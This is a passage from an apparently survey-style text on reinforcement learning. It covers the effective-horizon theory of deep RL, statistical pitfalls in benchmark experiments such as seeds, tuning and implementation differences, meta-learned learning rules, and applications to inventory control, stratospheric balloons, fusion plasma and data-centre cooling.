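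Suppose instead that the lock gives a reward of 1 for each correct dial, with the total given at the end. A correct first move now raises the average return by 1, whatever happens on the other dials. With 20 dials of two positions each, about 18 episodes per action are enough for a 50% chance of finding the whole combination.

| Dials | Effective horizon | Steps GORP needs | Worst-case bound in steps |
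|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.2 | 14,400 | 10 million |
| 100 | 8.6 | 3.8 million | 6 × 10³¹ |

For the original lock, which gives a reward only for the full combination, the effective horizon is about as long as the real one. Delaying the reward makes no difference here, because each random episode runs to the end and so includes any reward given there.

Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an effective horizon of at most 8.1 for the first 50 steps of Freeway, a game with three actions in which a chicken crosses a busy road. This gives a bound of about 18 million steps, compared with a worst-case bound of about 10²⁵. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

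GORP found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the 155 MDPs. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, some MDP with effective horizon H requires about T²Aᴴ/H steps. They have no such guarantee for PPO or DQN, only for two variants of GORP that resemble them more closely. The argument that the effective horizon explains deep reinforcement learning therefore depends on how well it predicts results.

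### Testing the predictions

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their bound with four others. The covering length is the number of random episodes needed for an even chance of trying every action in every state. The planning window is how far ahead an agent must look if it ignores all later rewards. The other two are the worst-case bound and the bound for R-MAX, which explores deliberately. Each cell in the table gives the figure for PPO first, then the figure for DQN.

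| Bound based on | Rank correlation with steps needed | Typical error factor | Accuracy in predicting success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 / 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ / 6 × 10¹⁰ | 63% / 76% |
| Covering length | 0.35 / 0.27 | 6 million / 4 million | 72% / 85% |
| Planning window | 0.69 / 0.58 | 110,000 / 80,000 | 75% / 85% |
| R-MAX | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 | 67% / 77% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 / 0.74 | 31 / 67 | 86% / 86% |

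The effective horizon ranks the MDPs by difficulty about as well as PPO's results predict DQN's (a correlation of 0.77). The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because they use whichever cut-off works best on the same data, and because always predicting success would be right 61 per cent of the time for PPO and 75 per cent for DQN. For DQN, the effective horizon is only one percentage point more accurate than two of the older measures.

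A harder test is whether the measure predicts the effect of changing a problem. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards without changing the optimal policy. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid mazes, with rewards for approaching the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in sample complexity was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. With the planning window as the predictor, it was 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN.

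The predicted sizes of the changes were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, while predicting no change would have been wrong by factors of 1.3 and 1.9. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon "accurately captures" the effect of shaping, which is more than these figures support. The comparison also leaves out any maze that an algorithm could solve only with shaping, or only without it, and those are the cases a practitioner would most want to predict.

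The other test started PPO from a policy already trained on either recordings of people playing Atari or other Procgen levels. The effective horizon can account for this if it is calculated with that policy in place of random play. Laidlaw and colleagues report that, over 82 MDPs, it accurately predicted the change in sample complexity, while the covering length was far off. The other three bounds can't predict any change, because they don't depend on the starting policy.

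### When the same plan gives different results

GORP learns a fixed sequence of actions, which works only if the same sequence always leads to the same states. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) removed this restriction in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They made the BRIDGE games random by giving each step a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the 155 games, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function still achieved at least 95 per cent of the best return.

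Their algorithm, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), can't average repeated attempts from one state, because it may never reach that state again. With k = 1, it plays many episodes, acting randomly from a given step onwards, and trains a neural network to predict the return from the state and action at that step. It then fixes the policy for that step, which is to take the action with the highest predicted return, and moves on to the next step. With a larger k, it trains a network on random play a few steps ahead and works back to that step using the Bellman equation.

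When k = 1, the network only has to predict the results of random play. This is ordinary supervised learning, so it avoids the double-sampling problem and doesn't require Bellman completeness. A larger k requires a further condition that limits how much errors grow from one step to the next.

In this setting the effective horizon is k + log_A(1/Δ²). Δ is the smallest gap, across all states, between the values of the best and next-best actions after k − 1 rounds of value iteration starting from the random policy's Q-function. With four actions, k = 1 and returns between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.1 gives an effective horizon of 4.3, and a gap of 0.001 gives 11. A single state with two nearly equal actions can therefore make the bound useless, even if choosing the worse action there would hardly reduce the return.

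The experiments compared algorithms instead of calculating this bound. In five million steps, PPO solved 96 of the random games, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the games that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. SQIRL's sample complexity had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, compared with 0.48 between PPO's and DQN's. SQIRL scored higher than both PPO and DQN on three of six full-length Atari games and lower than both on two.

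This is good evidence that random exploration and a few steps of lookahead are enough for many of these games. It is weaker evidence that PPO and DQN succeed for the same reason, because different methods can do well on the same games in different ways. Laidlaw and colleagues also searched for the best k and m separately for each game, and they present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning, not as a practical alternative.

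### Rewards for a correct answer

A language model that receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise is acting in a deterministic MDP with a goal. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function is optimal in this MDP. The proof relies on the assumption that each text can be reached in only one way, by adding its tokens in order. The earlier theorem about goals also covers this case, without that assumption.

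The theorem applies equally to easy and impossible questions, so it doesn't explain why a model learns to answer some of them. No learner could estimate the values from random tokens, because they so rarely form a correct answer.

ROVER, the algorithm from He and colleagues, departs from the theorem to get round this. It samples answers from a pre-trained model, represents Q-values by how much training has changed the model's log-probabilities, and credits every token with the final reward. On an eight-billion-parameter model, it averaged 48.4 per cent over seven benchmarks, six of them in mathematics, compared with 41.1 per cent for the best of four standard methods. The result is useful evidence for the algorithm but doesn't test the theorem, because the samples come from a model that already answers many of the questions correctly.

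### Short episodes and games

The short episodes matter more than the size of the dataset suggests. BRIDGE includes several games at more than one episode length, and the property often disappears in the longer versions. The table gives the smallest k for which it is optimal to look ahead k steps and value the resulting states by random play, and then the upper bound on the effective horizon.

| Game | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
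|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1 / 3.2 | 13 / 19.6 | 42 / 70.1 |
| Breakout | 1 / 5.4 | 3 / 17.3 | 74 / 87.0 |
| Freeway | 1 / 7.4 | 1 / 8.1 | 39 / 55.4 |

A hundred steps is only 50 seconds of play. The trend isn't uniform, since Freeway at 200 steps needs a k of only 3. The trend may arise partly because the definition requires perfect play, so a single state where random values mislead the agent breaks the property. The count of 104 out of 155 therefore depends on where Laidlaw and colleagues cut the episodes, and it would probably be lower for full games.

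Full Atari games couldn't be tabulated, so "Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" compares learning curves on deterministic versions of seven games lasting up to half an hour. GORP with k = 1 scored higher than both PPO and DQN in two games and higher than one of them in three more. Simple lookahead therefore remains competitive over long episodes, though the comparison doesn't show whether any of the three algorithms played well.

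The theory also doesn't fully explain the results on Pong. In the 30-step version, GORP took more than 80 million steps to find an optimal policy, while PPO and DQN each took fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the neural networks learned to hit the ball once and reused the skill in later rallies. The effective horizon can't account for this reuse because GORP learns what to do at each step separately.

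Like coverability, the effective horizon is hard to calculate without a full table of the MDP, and anyone who had that table could already solve the MDP. Researchers can use the measure to explain results after the fact, but engineers can't use it to predict whether a new problem will be easy.

All of the MDPs in BRIDGE are games or mazes, mostly designed for people to play or for researchers to test algorithms on. A designer who wants beginners to make progress may place rewards where unskilled players sometimes find them. Nobody designed drug dosing or inventory control with beginners in mind, and a correlation across games is no evidence that random actions are informative in a hospital. For the argument from generality, BRIDGE shows that experiments can find structure that theorists hadn't thought to assume. How common that structure is outside games has to be tested separately.

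### Changing one difficulty at a time

Existing games differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference makes one harder than another. Some researchers therefore build artificial problems in which they control the difficulty. Ian Osband and colleagues' bsuite is a collection of small experiments, each based on an expert's idea of a basic challenge in reinforcement learning. MDP Playground, by Raghu Rajan and colleagues, also tests algorithms along separate dimensions of difficulty. If a researcher changes only one dimension and performance falls, that change is the cause. Laidlaw and colleagues object that these suites use artificial problems and don't explain why a given change makes learning harder.

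Michelangelo Conserva and Paulo Rauber chose the problems in their 2022 benchmark suite, Colosseum, using calculated measures of hardness. One is the diameter, the expected number of steps the best policy needs to get between the two states that are furthest apart. It measures how hard an MDP is to explore. Another is the sum of the reciprocals of the gaps in value between the best action and each alternative, which measures how precisely a learner must estimate those values. A maze with a long corridor can have a large diameter and large gaps, while two slot machines with nearly equal payouts have a tiny diameter and a tiny gap. The need to calculate these measures limited Colosseum to MDPs small enough to write out as tables.

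In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) extended this approach to versions of Freeway and Breakout with millions of states, and to two kinds of small grid world. Their library, Pharos, can present the same MDP as an image or as a list of object positions. They trained DQN on both and tried to predict its regret from the effective horizon, the gaps and the diameter.

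A single linear model, which also included the type of game and the type of observation, explained only 9 per cent of the variation in regret. Separate models explained 60 per cent when DQN received numbers and 30 per cent when it received images. The single model fit poorly partly because it added the same amount to predicted regret for images in every game, although images made learning harder in the simple grid world and easier in Freeway and Breakout.

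The study is narrower than BRIDGE, with only four types of environment, and it measures regret over a fixed number of steps instead of the time taken to reach perfect play, so it doesn't overturn the earlier correlations. But DQN performed differently on the image and number versions of the same game, even though the two have exactly the same states, actions, transitions and rewards. Any measure calculated from the MDP alone, including any refinement of the effective horizon, must give both versions the same difficulty.

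## What can a benchmark experiment show about reinforcement learning in general?

Researchers state algorithms such as DQN and PPO for any MDP, then test them on a few dozen games or simulated robots. If someone drew 57 problems at random from a defined population and an algorithm solved them all, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on at most about 5 per cent of that population. The usual Atari set has 57 games, but they are not a random sample of any population. Researchers use them because they are varied and quick to simulate, and because scores on them are easy to compare with human scores. Researchers also tend to improve their algorithms on the same games they report results on, which would invalidate the calculation even if the games were a random sample.

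### What problem does an Atari experiment pose?

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) shows how loosely papers connect the MDP in their equations to the program in their experiments. Its main example is the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets agents play emulated Atari 2600 games.

Agents rarely act on a single screen, although one could treat it as the state. The emulator produces 60 frames a second. With the usual settings, it repeats each action for four frames, then combines the last two into one image by taking the brighter value of each pixel. The agent's network receives the four latest combined images together, which cover about a quarter of a second. When Castro trained DQN on five games with other numbers of skipped and stacked frames, its scores changed a great deal.

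Castro takes this as a sign that the screens don't form an MDP. That conclusion is right, though the scores alone are weak evidence for it, because skipping frames also changes how long each action lasts. The emulator's memory holds the full state of the game and the agent sees only images, so the game is a POMDP. Stacking frames is a rough substitute for remembering the whole history.

The actions depend on settings too. The joystick has nine positions and a fire button, which gives 18 possible actions. Most libraries offer only those that have different effects in a given game, which leaves eight in Phoenix. People played Pong and Breakout with a paddle controller that turned smoothly, but agents can only choose among a few fixed moves.

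Most libraries clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so an agent receives the same reward whether the game awards 1 point or 1,000. Libraries also differ in what happens when the player loses a life. By default, Dopamine and Gymnasium let the episode continue, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end it. A move that earns 50 points but loses a life may be worthwhile for a player with two lives left, but an agent whose episode ends there never learns what the player could have earned with the remaining lives. Castro found that this setting alone can have a large effect on DQN's score. Two researchers who both report results for "DQN on Atari" may therefore have trained it on different MDPs without knowing it.

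### Training on one problem and scoring on another

Agents usually train with a discount factor of about 0.99, but researchers report the undiscounted sum of points in an episode. At 15 decisions a second, the training objective gives a point 20 seconds away about 5 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. The reported score counts both in full, over episodes that can last up to half an hour.

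Such a mismatch can reverse a comparison. In Buckman's Pong example, the better solver of the simplified game scores 18 on the original game, while the worse solver scores 19.

The same issue arises with PopArt, which removes a simplification by letting agents learn from unclipped rewards. This brings the training problem closer to the original game but makes it harder, so PopArt may score no better on the original game than a method that trains on clipped rewards. Buckman would compare PopArt with other methods that train on unclipped rewards, where its advantage is much clearer. Someone who only wants a high score at Pong can reasonably ignore that comparison. A score on the training problem is evidence of how well an algorithm solves MDPs, while a score on the original game also depends on how well the simplifications preserve the task.

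### Which games count?

Castro also compared DQN with Rainbow, which adds several later improvements to DQN, on different subsets of the Atari games. Which one ranked higher depended on the subset.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, give figures for a similar reversal on simulated robots. They ran four deep reinforcement learning algorithms with default settings and averaged the returns:

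| Robot | DDPG | ACKTR | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 3,043 | 1,255 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,715 | 2,965 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 2,926 | 3,072 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 107 | 214 |

The algorithms' ranking on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, is the exact reverse of their ranking on the other three robots. TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, earns the highest return on three of the four robots but has the lowest unweighted average, because returns on HalfCheetah are so much larger than those on Swimmer. Returns can also be misleading about what a robot has learned. In Swimmer, curling up and flailing earns a return of about 130, more than three of the four algorithms earned.

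Researchers usually rescale the scores before averaging them, but they still have to decide how much each problem counts. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) tested weights that come from a two-player game, in which one player picks algorithms and the other picks the weights that make those algorithms look worst. At the game's equilibrium, no algorithm can come first merely because the weights favour it. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the weights don't reflect how often anyone faces each problem.

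### How many runs are enough?

The same algorithm with the same settings can give different results, because its neural network starts with random weights and the agent explores at random. A number called the seed determines these random choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes ten runs on one of the simplest control tasks, balancing a pendulum. The runs differed only in their seed, and three of them failed.

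Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah and divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the p-value means little if someone chose this division for its large difference. But no deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used more than five seeds, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) points out.

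In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues measured how much the number of training runs affects published comparisons. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows about two hours of play per game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs and recalculated the median score across the games, the usual summary. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs, but a reasonably precise median required 50 to 100.

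One test compared an algorithm called SPR with a copy whose scores had been raised by a fixed percentage. Detecting a rise of 25 per cent took 25 runs, and detecting a rise of 10 per cent took 100. Small samples also bias the median. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, SPR's expected median with five runs differed from its median with 100 by 0.03, compared with an average improvement of 0.08 over a rival algorithm.

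Some apparent progress came from a change in scoring. The published results for an algorithm called CURL used the highest score from several evaluations instead of the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm, DER, the same way, it did far better than CURL. On the Procgen benchmark, they found that several published improvements had only a 50 to 70 per cent chance of beating the earlier method on a randomly chosen game, where 50 per cent would mean the two methods were evenly matched.

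Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. An algorithm can score zero on nearly half the games without lowering its median, but its interquartile mean would fall sharply. Detecting the same improvement also takes fewer runs with the interquartile mean than with the median.

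Jordan and colleagues used smaller problems, which made it feasible to run each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic environments. They treated the results of all these runs as the true values, drew small samples from them, and checked how often 95 per cent confidence intervals contained those values. They advise against trusting such intervals with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and environment, and found that identifying the best algorithm can take 1,000 or more. Agarwal and colleagues had found the intervals wide but reliable with only ten runs. The two studies used different problems, summaries and scales, so neither 100 nor ten runs is a general rule.

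Few groups have the computing power for 100 runs on large benchmarks. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on 50 Atari games, at the standard training length, take more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor. At that rate, 100 runs of a single algorithm would take about 55 years.

Pairing runs is a way to gain precision with less computation. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest giving both algorithms the same random starting conditions and comparing their scores pair by pair. Suppose one algorithm scores 10, 50 and 90 from three starting positions, and another scores 12, 52 and 92 from the same positions. The averages, 50 and 52, differ little compared with the spread of the scores, but the second algorithm scores 2 higher from every position.

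More runs and better statistics reduce the uncertainty about the games in the benchmark. They provide no information about any other problem.

### Tuning and implementation

Hyperparameters are settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the size of each update to the network. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) counts 16 in DQN and 25 in Rainbow. If a researcher tunes them separately for each game, the final scores depend on the search for good settings as well as on the algorithm.

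To measure an algorithm's dependence on this tuning, Adkins and colleagues take its average score with the best settings for each environment, and subtract the best average that any one fixed setting achieves. Suppose three settings give these scores on two robots:

| Setting | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

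Using A for the first robot and B for the second gives an average of 0.85. The best fixed setting, C, gives 0.7, so the sensitivity is 0.15.

Adkins and colleagues ran PPO and six variants of it on five simulated robots. They ran each algorithm 200 times on each robot at each of 625 settings (five values for each of four hyperparameters), more than 4.3 million runs in total. The variants rescale what the agent observes or the quantities it learns from, and other researchers had recommended some of them to make tuning less important. None of the six both raised performance and lowered sensitivity to hyperparameters. Three of them rescale PPO's estimates of how much better an action is than the policy's average. All three raised both performance and sensitivity, and in two of them sensitivity rose more. An algorithm can therefore look better partly because it gains more from tuning.

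The five robots are fairly similar, so one might have expected a single setting to suit them all. But measured sensitivity depends on the choice of environments. Adding a few easy ones, where every setting works, would make an algorithm look less sensitive.

Someone with a new problem gets the tuned performance only if they can run the search for good settings. An engineer with a simulated robot can try 625 settings, which a doctor treating patients can't do.

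Tuning can also reverse a published ranking. Castro recalls that Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues reported their method, SimPLe, beating Rainbow on Atari 100k. Hado van Hasselt and colleagues then showed that a properly tuned Rainbow was much stronger.

Differences in code can have effects just as large. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same hyperparameters and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. With PPO on Hopper, changing the policy network's two layers from 64 units each to 400 and 300 cut the return from 2,790 to 61. An algorithm reported to outperform PPO may therefore have outperformed only one version of it.

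### Practice in 2025 and how to improve it

Castro says that most researchers now report scores relative to a human player, averaged over many games and several seeds. The creators of the Atari benchmark tuned on five games and tested on others, a practice that has become less common. Training lengths range from 400,000 to 200 million frames, and a 2024 study by Johan Obando Ceron and colleagues found that the ranking of algorithms can depend on the length. Castro's own plots include confidence intervals but average only five seeds.

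Some developers fix an algorithm's hyperparameters in advance instead of tuning them for each task. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) presents Dreamer, an algorithm that learned more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters. This is much better evidence of generality than 150 separately tuned results, although designers can still adjust an algorithm after seeing how it performs on the test tasks. Dreamer's developers chose one high-quality implementation of PPO for comparison because the public implementations vary so much in performance.

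Castro wants researchers to spend less effort on showing that agents perform well and more on understanding why. The paper makes six recommendations:

1. State exactly how the software and its settings correspond to an MDP or POMDP.
2. Report the discount factors for training and for evaluation, and use the same evaluation discount for every algorithm.
3. State the length of training and explain how it relates to the research question.
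4. Name the environments used for tuning and those used for comparison, and ideally keep them separate.
5. Rely less on aggregate scores and more on results for each game.
6. Prefer benchmarks that are well understood, diverse, easy to extend and free of experimenter bias.

The first four require little extra effort and would have exposed several of the problems above. The fifth makes the shortage of runs worse. If two algorithms were equally good on all 57 games, separate tests at the 5 per cent level would show a difference on about three of them. Correcting for this requires stricter tests and therefore more runs.

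On the sixth, Castro defends Atari by arguing that professional designers made the games for people to enjoy, so researchers couldn't tailor them to their algorithms. That removes one bias, but games made for people may still be unusually easy to explore at random, a bias that also affects BRIDGE.

### Experiments meant to explain

Jordan and colleagues think benchmarks can't be the main evidence for an algorithm, because reliable rankings take too much computation and don't explain why an algorithm did well. They reviewed 144 reinforcement learning papers with experiments from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. Of these, 131 included a benchmark comparison and 51 tested how an algorithm works. They call this second kind of experiment scientific testing, a term from a 1995 paper by Hooker.

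In one of their own examples, Jordan and colleagues asked whether exploration methods improve an agent's choices everywhere or only in the states it visits often. The agent moves through four rooms with two goals, one worth 5 that is 10 steps from the start and one worth 10 that is 17 steps away. One method adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. Another starts episodes in states it has rarely visited. The maze is small enough to calculate the best achievable value of every state, so they could measure how far each agent was from it.

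Over 100 runs, the exploration methods improved the policy across more of the maze than the basic algorithm did, and restarts helped most. None of the methods came close to the best values, which might not have been clear from final scores. Jordan and colleagues suspect this was partly because the learning updates never got smaller, but they left testing that for another experiment.

This experiment took much less computation than a reliable benchmark, but it involved only one maze. The explanation that agents learn to act well in the places where they get practice may carry over to other problems. To apply it to a new problem, a researcher has to know whether the problem allows restarts and whether its rarely visited states matter.

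A tiny experiment can disprove a claim about every MDP. A single failure is enough to show that an algorithm doesn't always converge, though no number of successes would prove that it does. Patterson and colleagues give the example of a seven-state problem that Leemon Baird published in 1995. It shows that temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, can diverge when it uses function approximation and learns about one policy from another policy's data.

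In later experiments on Baird's problem, learning towards a copy of the estimates that is updated only occasionally, as in DQN, seems to prevent the divergence, although no theory suggests that it should. Emphatic TD should converge in theory, but its estimates vary so much that it converges very poorly in practice.

Patterson and colleagues would keep benchmarks mainly to check that nothing is obviously wrong. Even easy benchmarks can reveal a weakness. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A simple algorithm with hand-designed features learns this in about a dozen episodes, while DQN takes much longer and settles on a worse policy. Patterson and colleagues also quote Hooker's comparison with structural engineering. Engineers test materials separately in a laboratory rather than holding competitions between whole bridges, because each bridge combines too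 many design choices and they could build only a few a year.

Engineers can use a well-tested theory to predict how a bridge will behave from the properties of its steel, but reinforcement learning has no comparable theory for predicting an agent's performance on a new problem from its behaviour in a four-room maze. Researchers therefore still need to test complete systems.

### Learning the algorithm from many environments

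Another approach is to let a program work out the learning rule. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, summarise a paper in *Nature* in which they did this with a large population of agents, each in its own environment. In an ordinary algorithm, a person writes the formula that determines how an agent changes after each batch of experience. Here a neural network, the meta-network, does that job:

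1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing useful.
2. Each agent acts in its environment. The meta-network takes in the agent's predictions and rewards, and its output determines how the agent's policy and predictions change.
3. The system estimates how a small change to the meta-network would affect the agents' performance, and adjusts the meta-network to improve it.
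4. After many rounds, the developers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents in new environments.

The agents also make some predictions whose meaning nobody specified. Under the final rule, these predictions turned out to contain information about upcoming events, such as large rewards.

Junhyuk Oh, Iurii Kemaev and colleagues learned a reinforcement learning rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games and tested it on the Procgen games and on DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. They then added those environments to the training set to learn a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that performance improved as the number and variety of training environments increased.

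This design addresses part of the inferential problem. The training environments are documented and differ from the test environments, and researchers can measure how performance changes as the training set grows. But people chose both sets, and nearly all the environments are games, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of problem.

The similarity between training and test problems may matter less than one would expect. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) used an earlier version of the method in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* to learn a rule entirely on toy environments, and the rule still worked to some extent on Atari games. Some researchers learn the rule with the method above, while others use evolution or ask a language model to propose code. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that hardly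 anyone had compared these approaches. Such a comparison also needs benchmarks, so it raises the same questions about seeds, tuning and the choice of environments.

### Does hardness make experiments necessary?

The lower bounds show that no algorithm is efficient on every MDP, so any guarantee of efficiency must be limited to some class of MDPs. They leave open how to find a useful class, and therefore don't establish the stronger conclusion of the argument from generality, that researchers must study real problems by experiment.

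Sometimes existing knowledge is enough, as with the boat's nearly linear dynamics. Irpan describes 2012 work in which Yuval Tassa and colleagues controlled simulated robots without training, by planning with the simulator's own physics model. Irpan used it to argue that generality has a drawback, because a method that assumes only an MDP needs vast amounts of data to learn what an engineer could have programmed in. This supports the second step of the argument, but the solution came from a known physics model rather than from an experiment with learning algorithms.

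When researchers can't derive a problem's structure, they have to examine the problem itself, and comparing algorithms is an inefficient way to do that. A benchmark score depends on the algorithm, its settings, the code and luck as well as the structure of the games, and an average over 57 games doesn't even show which games were easy for the algorithm. Laidlaw and colleagues learned more about structure from an empirical study that was mainly about the problems, in which they calculated the values of random play in each of their 155 MDPs.

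Worst-case hardness alone doesn't justify experiments, but they would be useful even if no MDP were hard. Even for a tabular MDP with 100 states, the worst-case guarantee can allow about 2 million episodes. If the transition probabilities are unknown, theory can't establish whether a particular problem of that size needs 2 million episodes or a thousand, and the simplest way to find out is to run the algorithm.

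The lower bounds limit what a benchmark can show. Every algorithm, including one that a program has discovered, needs an enormous number of episodes on some MDP. Evidence that an algorithm is general must therefore refer to some range of problems, and a list of 57 games doesn't define one. A company that wants to run a single warehouse doesn't need such a range, because it can test the algorithm on a simulation of that warehouse.

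## What structure have real-world applications and language-model training relied on?

Amazon built a simulation from its sales records. It could do this because customers' demand doesn't depend on how much stock the company orders. Other applications outside games have relied on accurate physical models, nearly linear dynamics or a reward at every step. Language models rely on pretraining, which makes correct answers common enough for trial and error to find some.

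### Replaying past demand

*Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that decides each week how many units of a product to order. The state contains the current stock, the orders on their way and the product's history, including past demand, prices and costs. The reward is the week's revenue minus the cost of the units ordered. Delivery times are random, and the company loses the sale if a product is out of stock.

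The company controls only its orders. Madeka and colleagues treat demand, prices and delivery times as exogenous, meaning that the agent's actions don't affect them. This lets them use past records as a simulator:

1. Take a product's weekly record of demand, prices and costs.
2. Give the new policy a starting stock and let it place an order.
3. Add any deliveries that have arrived, then subtract the demand recorded for that week. If demand exceeds the stock, the stock falls to zero.
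4. Calculate the reward and move on to the next week.

Suppose a shop recorded demand for 6 units in one week and 9 in the next. Each unit costs $5 and sells for $12, and the shop starts with 10. A policy that orders 5 units to arrive in the second week sells 15 and makes 15 × 12 − 5 × 5 = $155. A policy that orders nothing sells 10 and makes $120. The shop can use the same two weeks of records to score these policies and a million others.

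This avoids the difficulty of the combination lock, where each episode tests only one policy. Madeka and colleagues prove that if n products have independent histories, the estimated average return of every policy in a class of N is, with probability 1 − δ, within

(range of possible returns) × √(log(2N/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. Their data covered 80,000 products. For 2¹⁰⁰ policies and δ = 0.05, the error is about 2 per cent of the range. Real products aren't independent, since a holiday or a recession affects thousands of them at once, so the formula is probably too optimistic.

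The records also need a correction, because sales understate demand when a product runs out. Madeka and colleagues estimate the missing demand from visits to the product's web page. If 5 per cent of visitors usually buy, and 400 people visited while the product was out of stock, the correction adds 20 units to that week's demand.

Known equations determine the stock and the profit, so a program can calculate how a small change to the policy network would change total profit. Madeka and colleagues' method, DirectBackprop, uses this calculation to improve the network instead of trying random actions. On records from 19 later weeks, it earned 79 per cent as much as an oracle that knew the future, compared with 65 per cent for a standard ordering rule. Two general deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A3C and SAC, earned about 71 per cent, less than the 74 per cent earned by a hand-adjusted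 version of the standard rule.

Amazon then ran a randomised trial on 10,000 products for 26 weeks. DirectBackprop held about 12 per cent less inventory than the existing system, give or take 6 percentage points, with no statistically detectable change in revenue. The trial matters because the simulator simplifies reality, for example by assuming that suppliers always deliver the full order. A replay would also mislead if empty shelves drove customers away permanently, as slow service does at the service station described earlier.

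Later inventory research has kept this approach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) argues for methods built around the structure of inventory problems rather than generic algorithms, and notes that the field lacks standard benchmarks. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) likewise separates what the agent influences from what it doesn't, and trains policies by replaying historical data.

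### Balloons, plasma and cooling

Engineers have also used reinforcement learning to control physical systems:

| System | Main observations | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratospheric balloon | Position, power, estimated winds | Rise, sink or stay | Highest within 50 km of a target |
| Fusion plasma | 92 sensor readings | Voltages for 19 magnetic coils | Closeness to the desired shape and current |
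| Data-centre cooling | Temperatures and air pressures | Fan speeds and water valves | Penalty for poor conditions and wasted energy |

The balloons belonged to Loon, which provided internet access until Alphabet, its parent company, closed it for commercial reasons in January 2021. They had no engines, so they rose or sank to find a wind in a useful direction. In 2020, Marc Bellemare and colleagues reported training a controller on historical winds with added noise. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, its balloons stayed within range 79 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Loon's earlier controller. A balloon doesn't change the wind, so this problem has the same useful feature as Amazon's.

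A plasma responds to the agent's actions, so replaying old data wouldn't work. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues reported that they had trained a controller in a physics simulator and then run it on a fusion device in Lausanne without further training. During training, they penalised the agent for entering conditions where the simulator was unreliable. On the device, the controller set the coil voltages 10,000 times a second and held plasmas in several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on simulation and control for SPARC, a larger device then under construction.

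In 2018 Nevena Lazic and colleagues reported controlling the cooling of a Google data centre without a detailed simulator. They fitted a linear model after a few hours of cautious exploration and used it to plan ahead. The system kept the server floor within its limits at lower cost than the existing controllers. In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in live tests on the cooling systems of two other facilities.

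### A disputed result and nine obstacles

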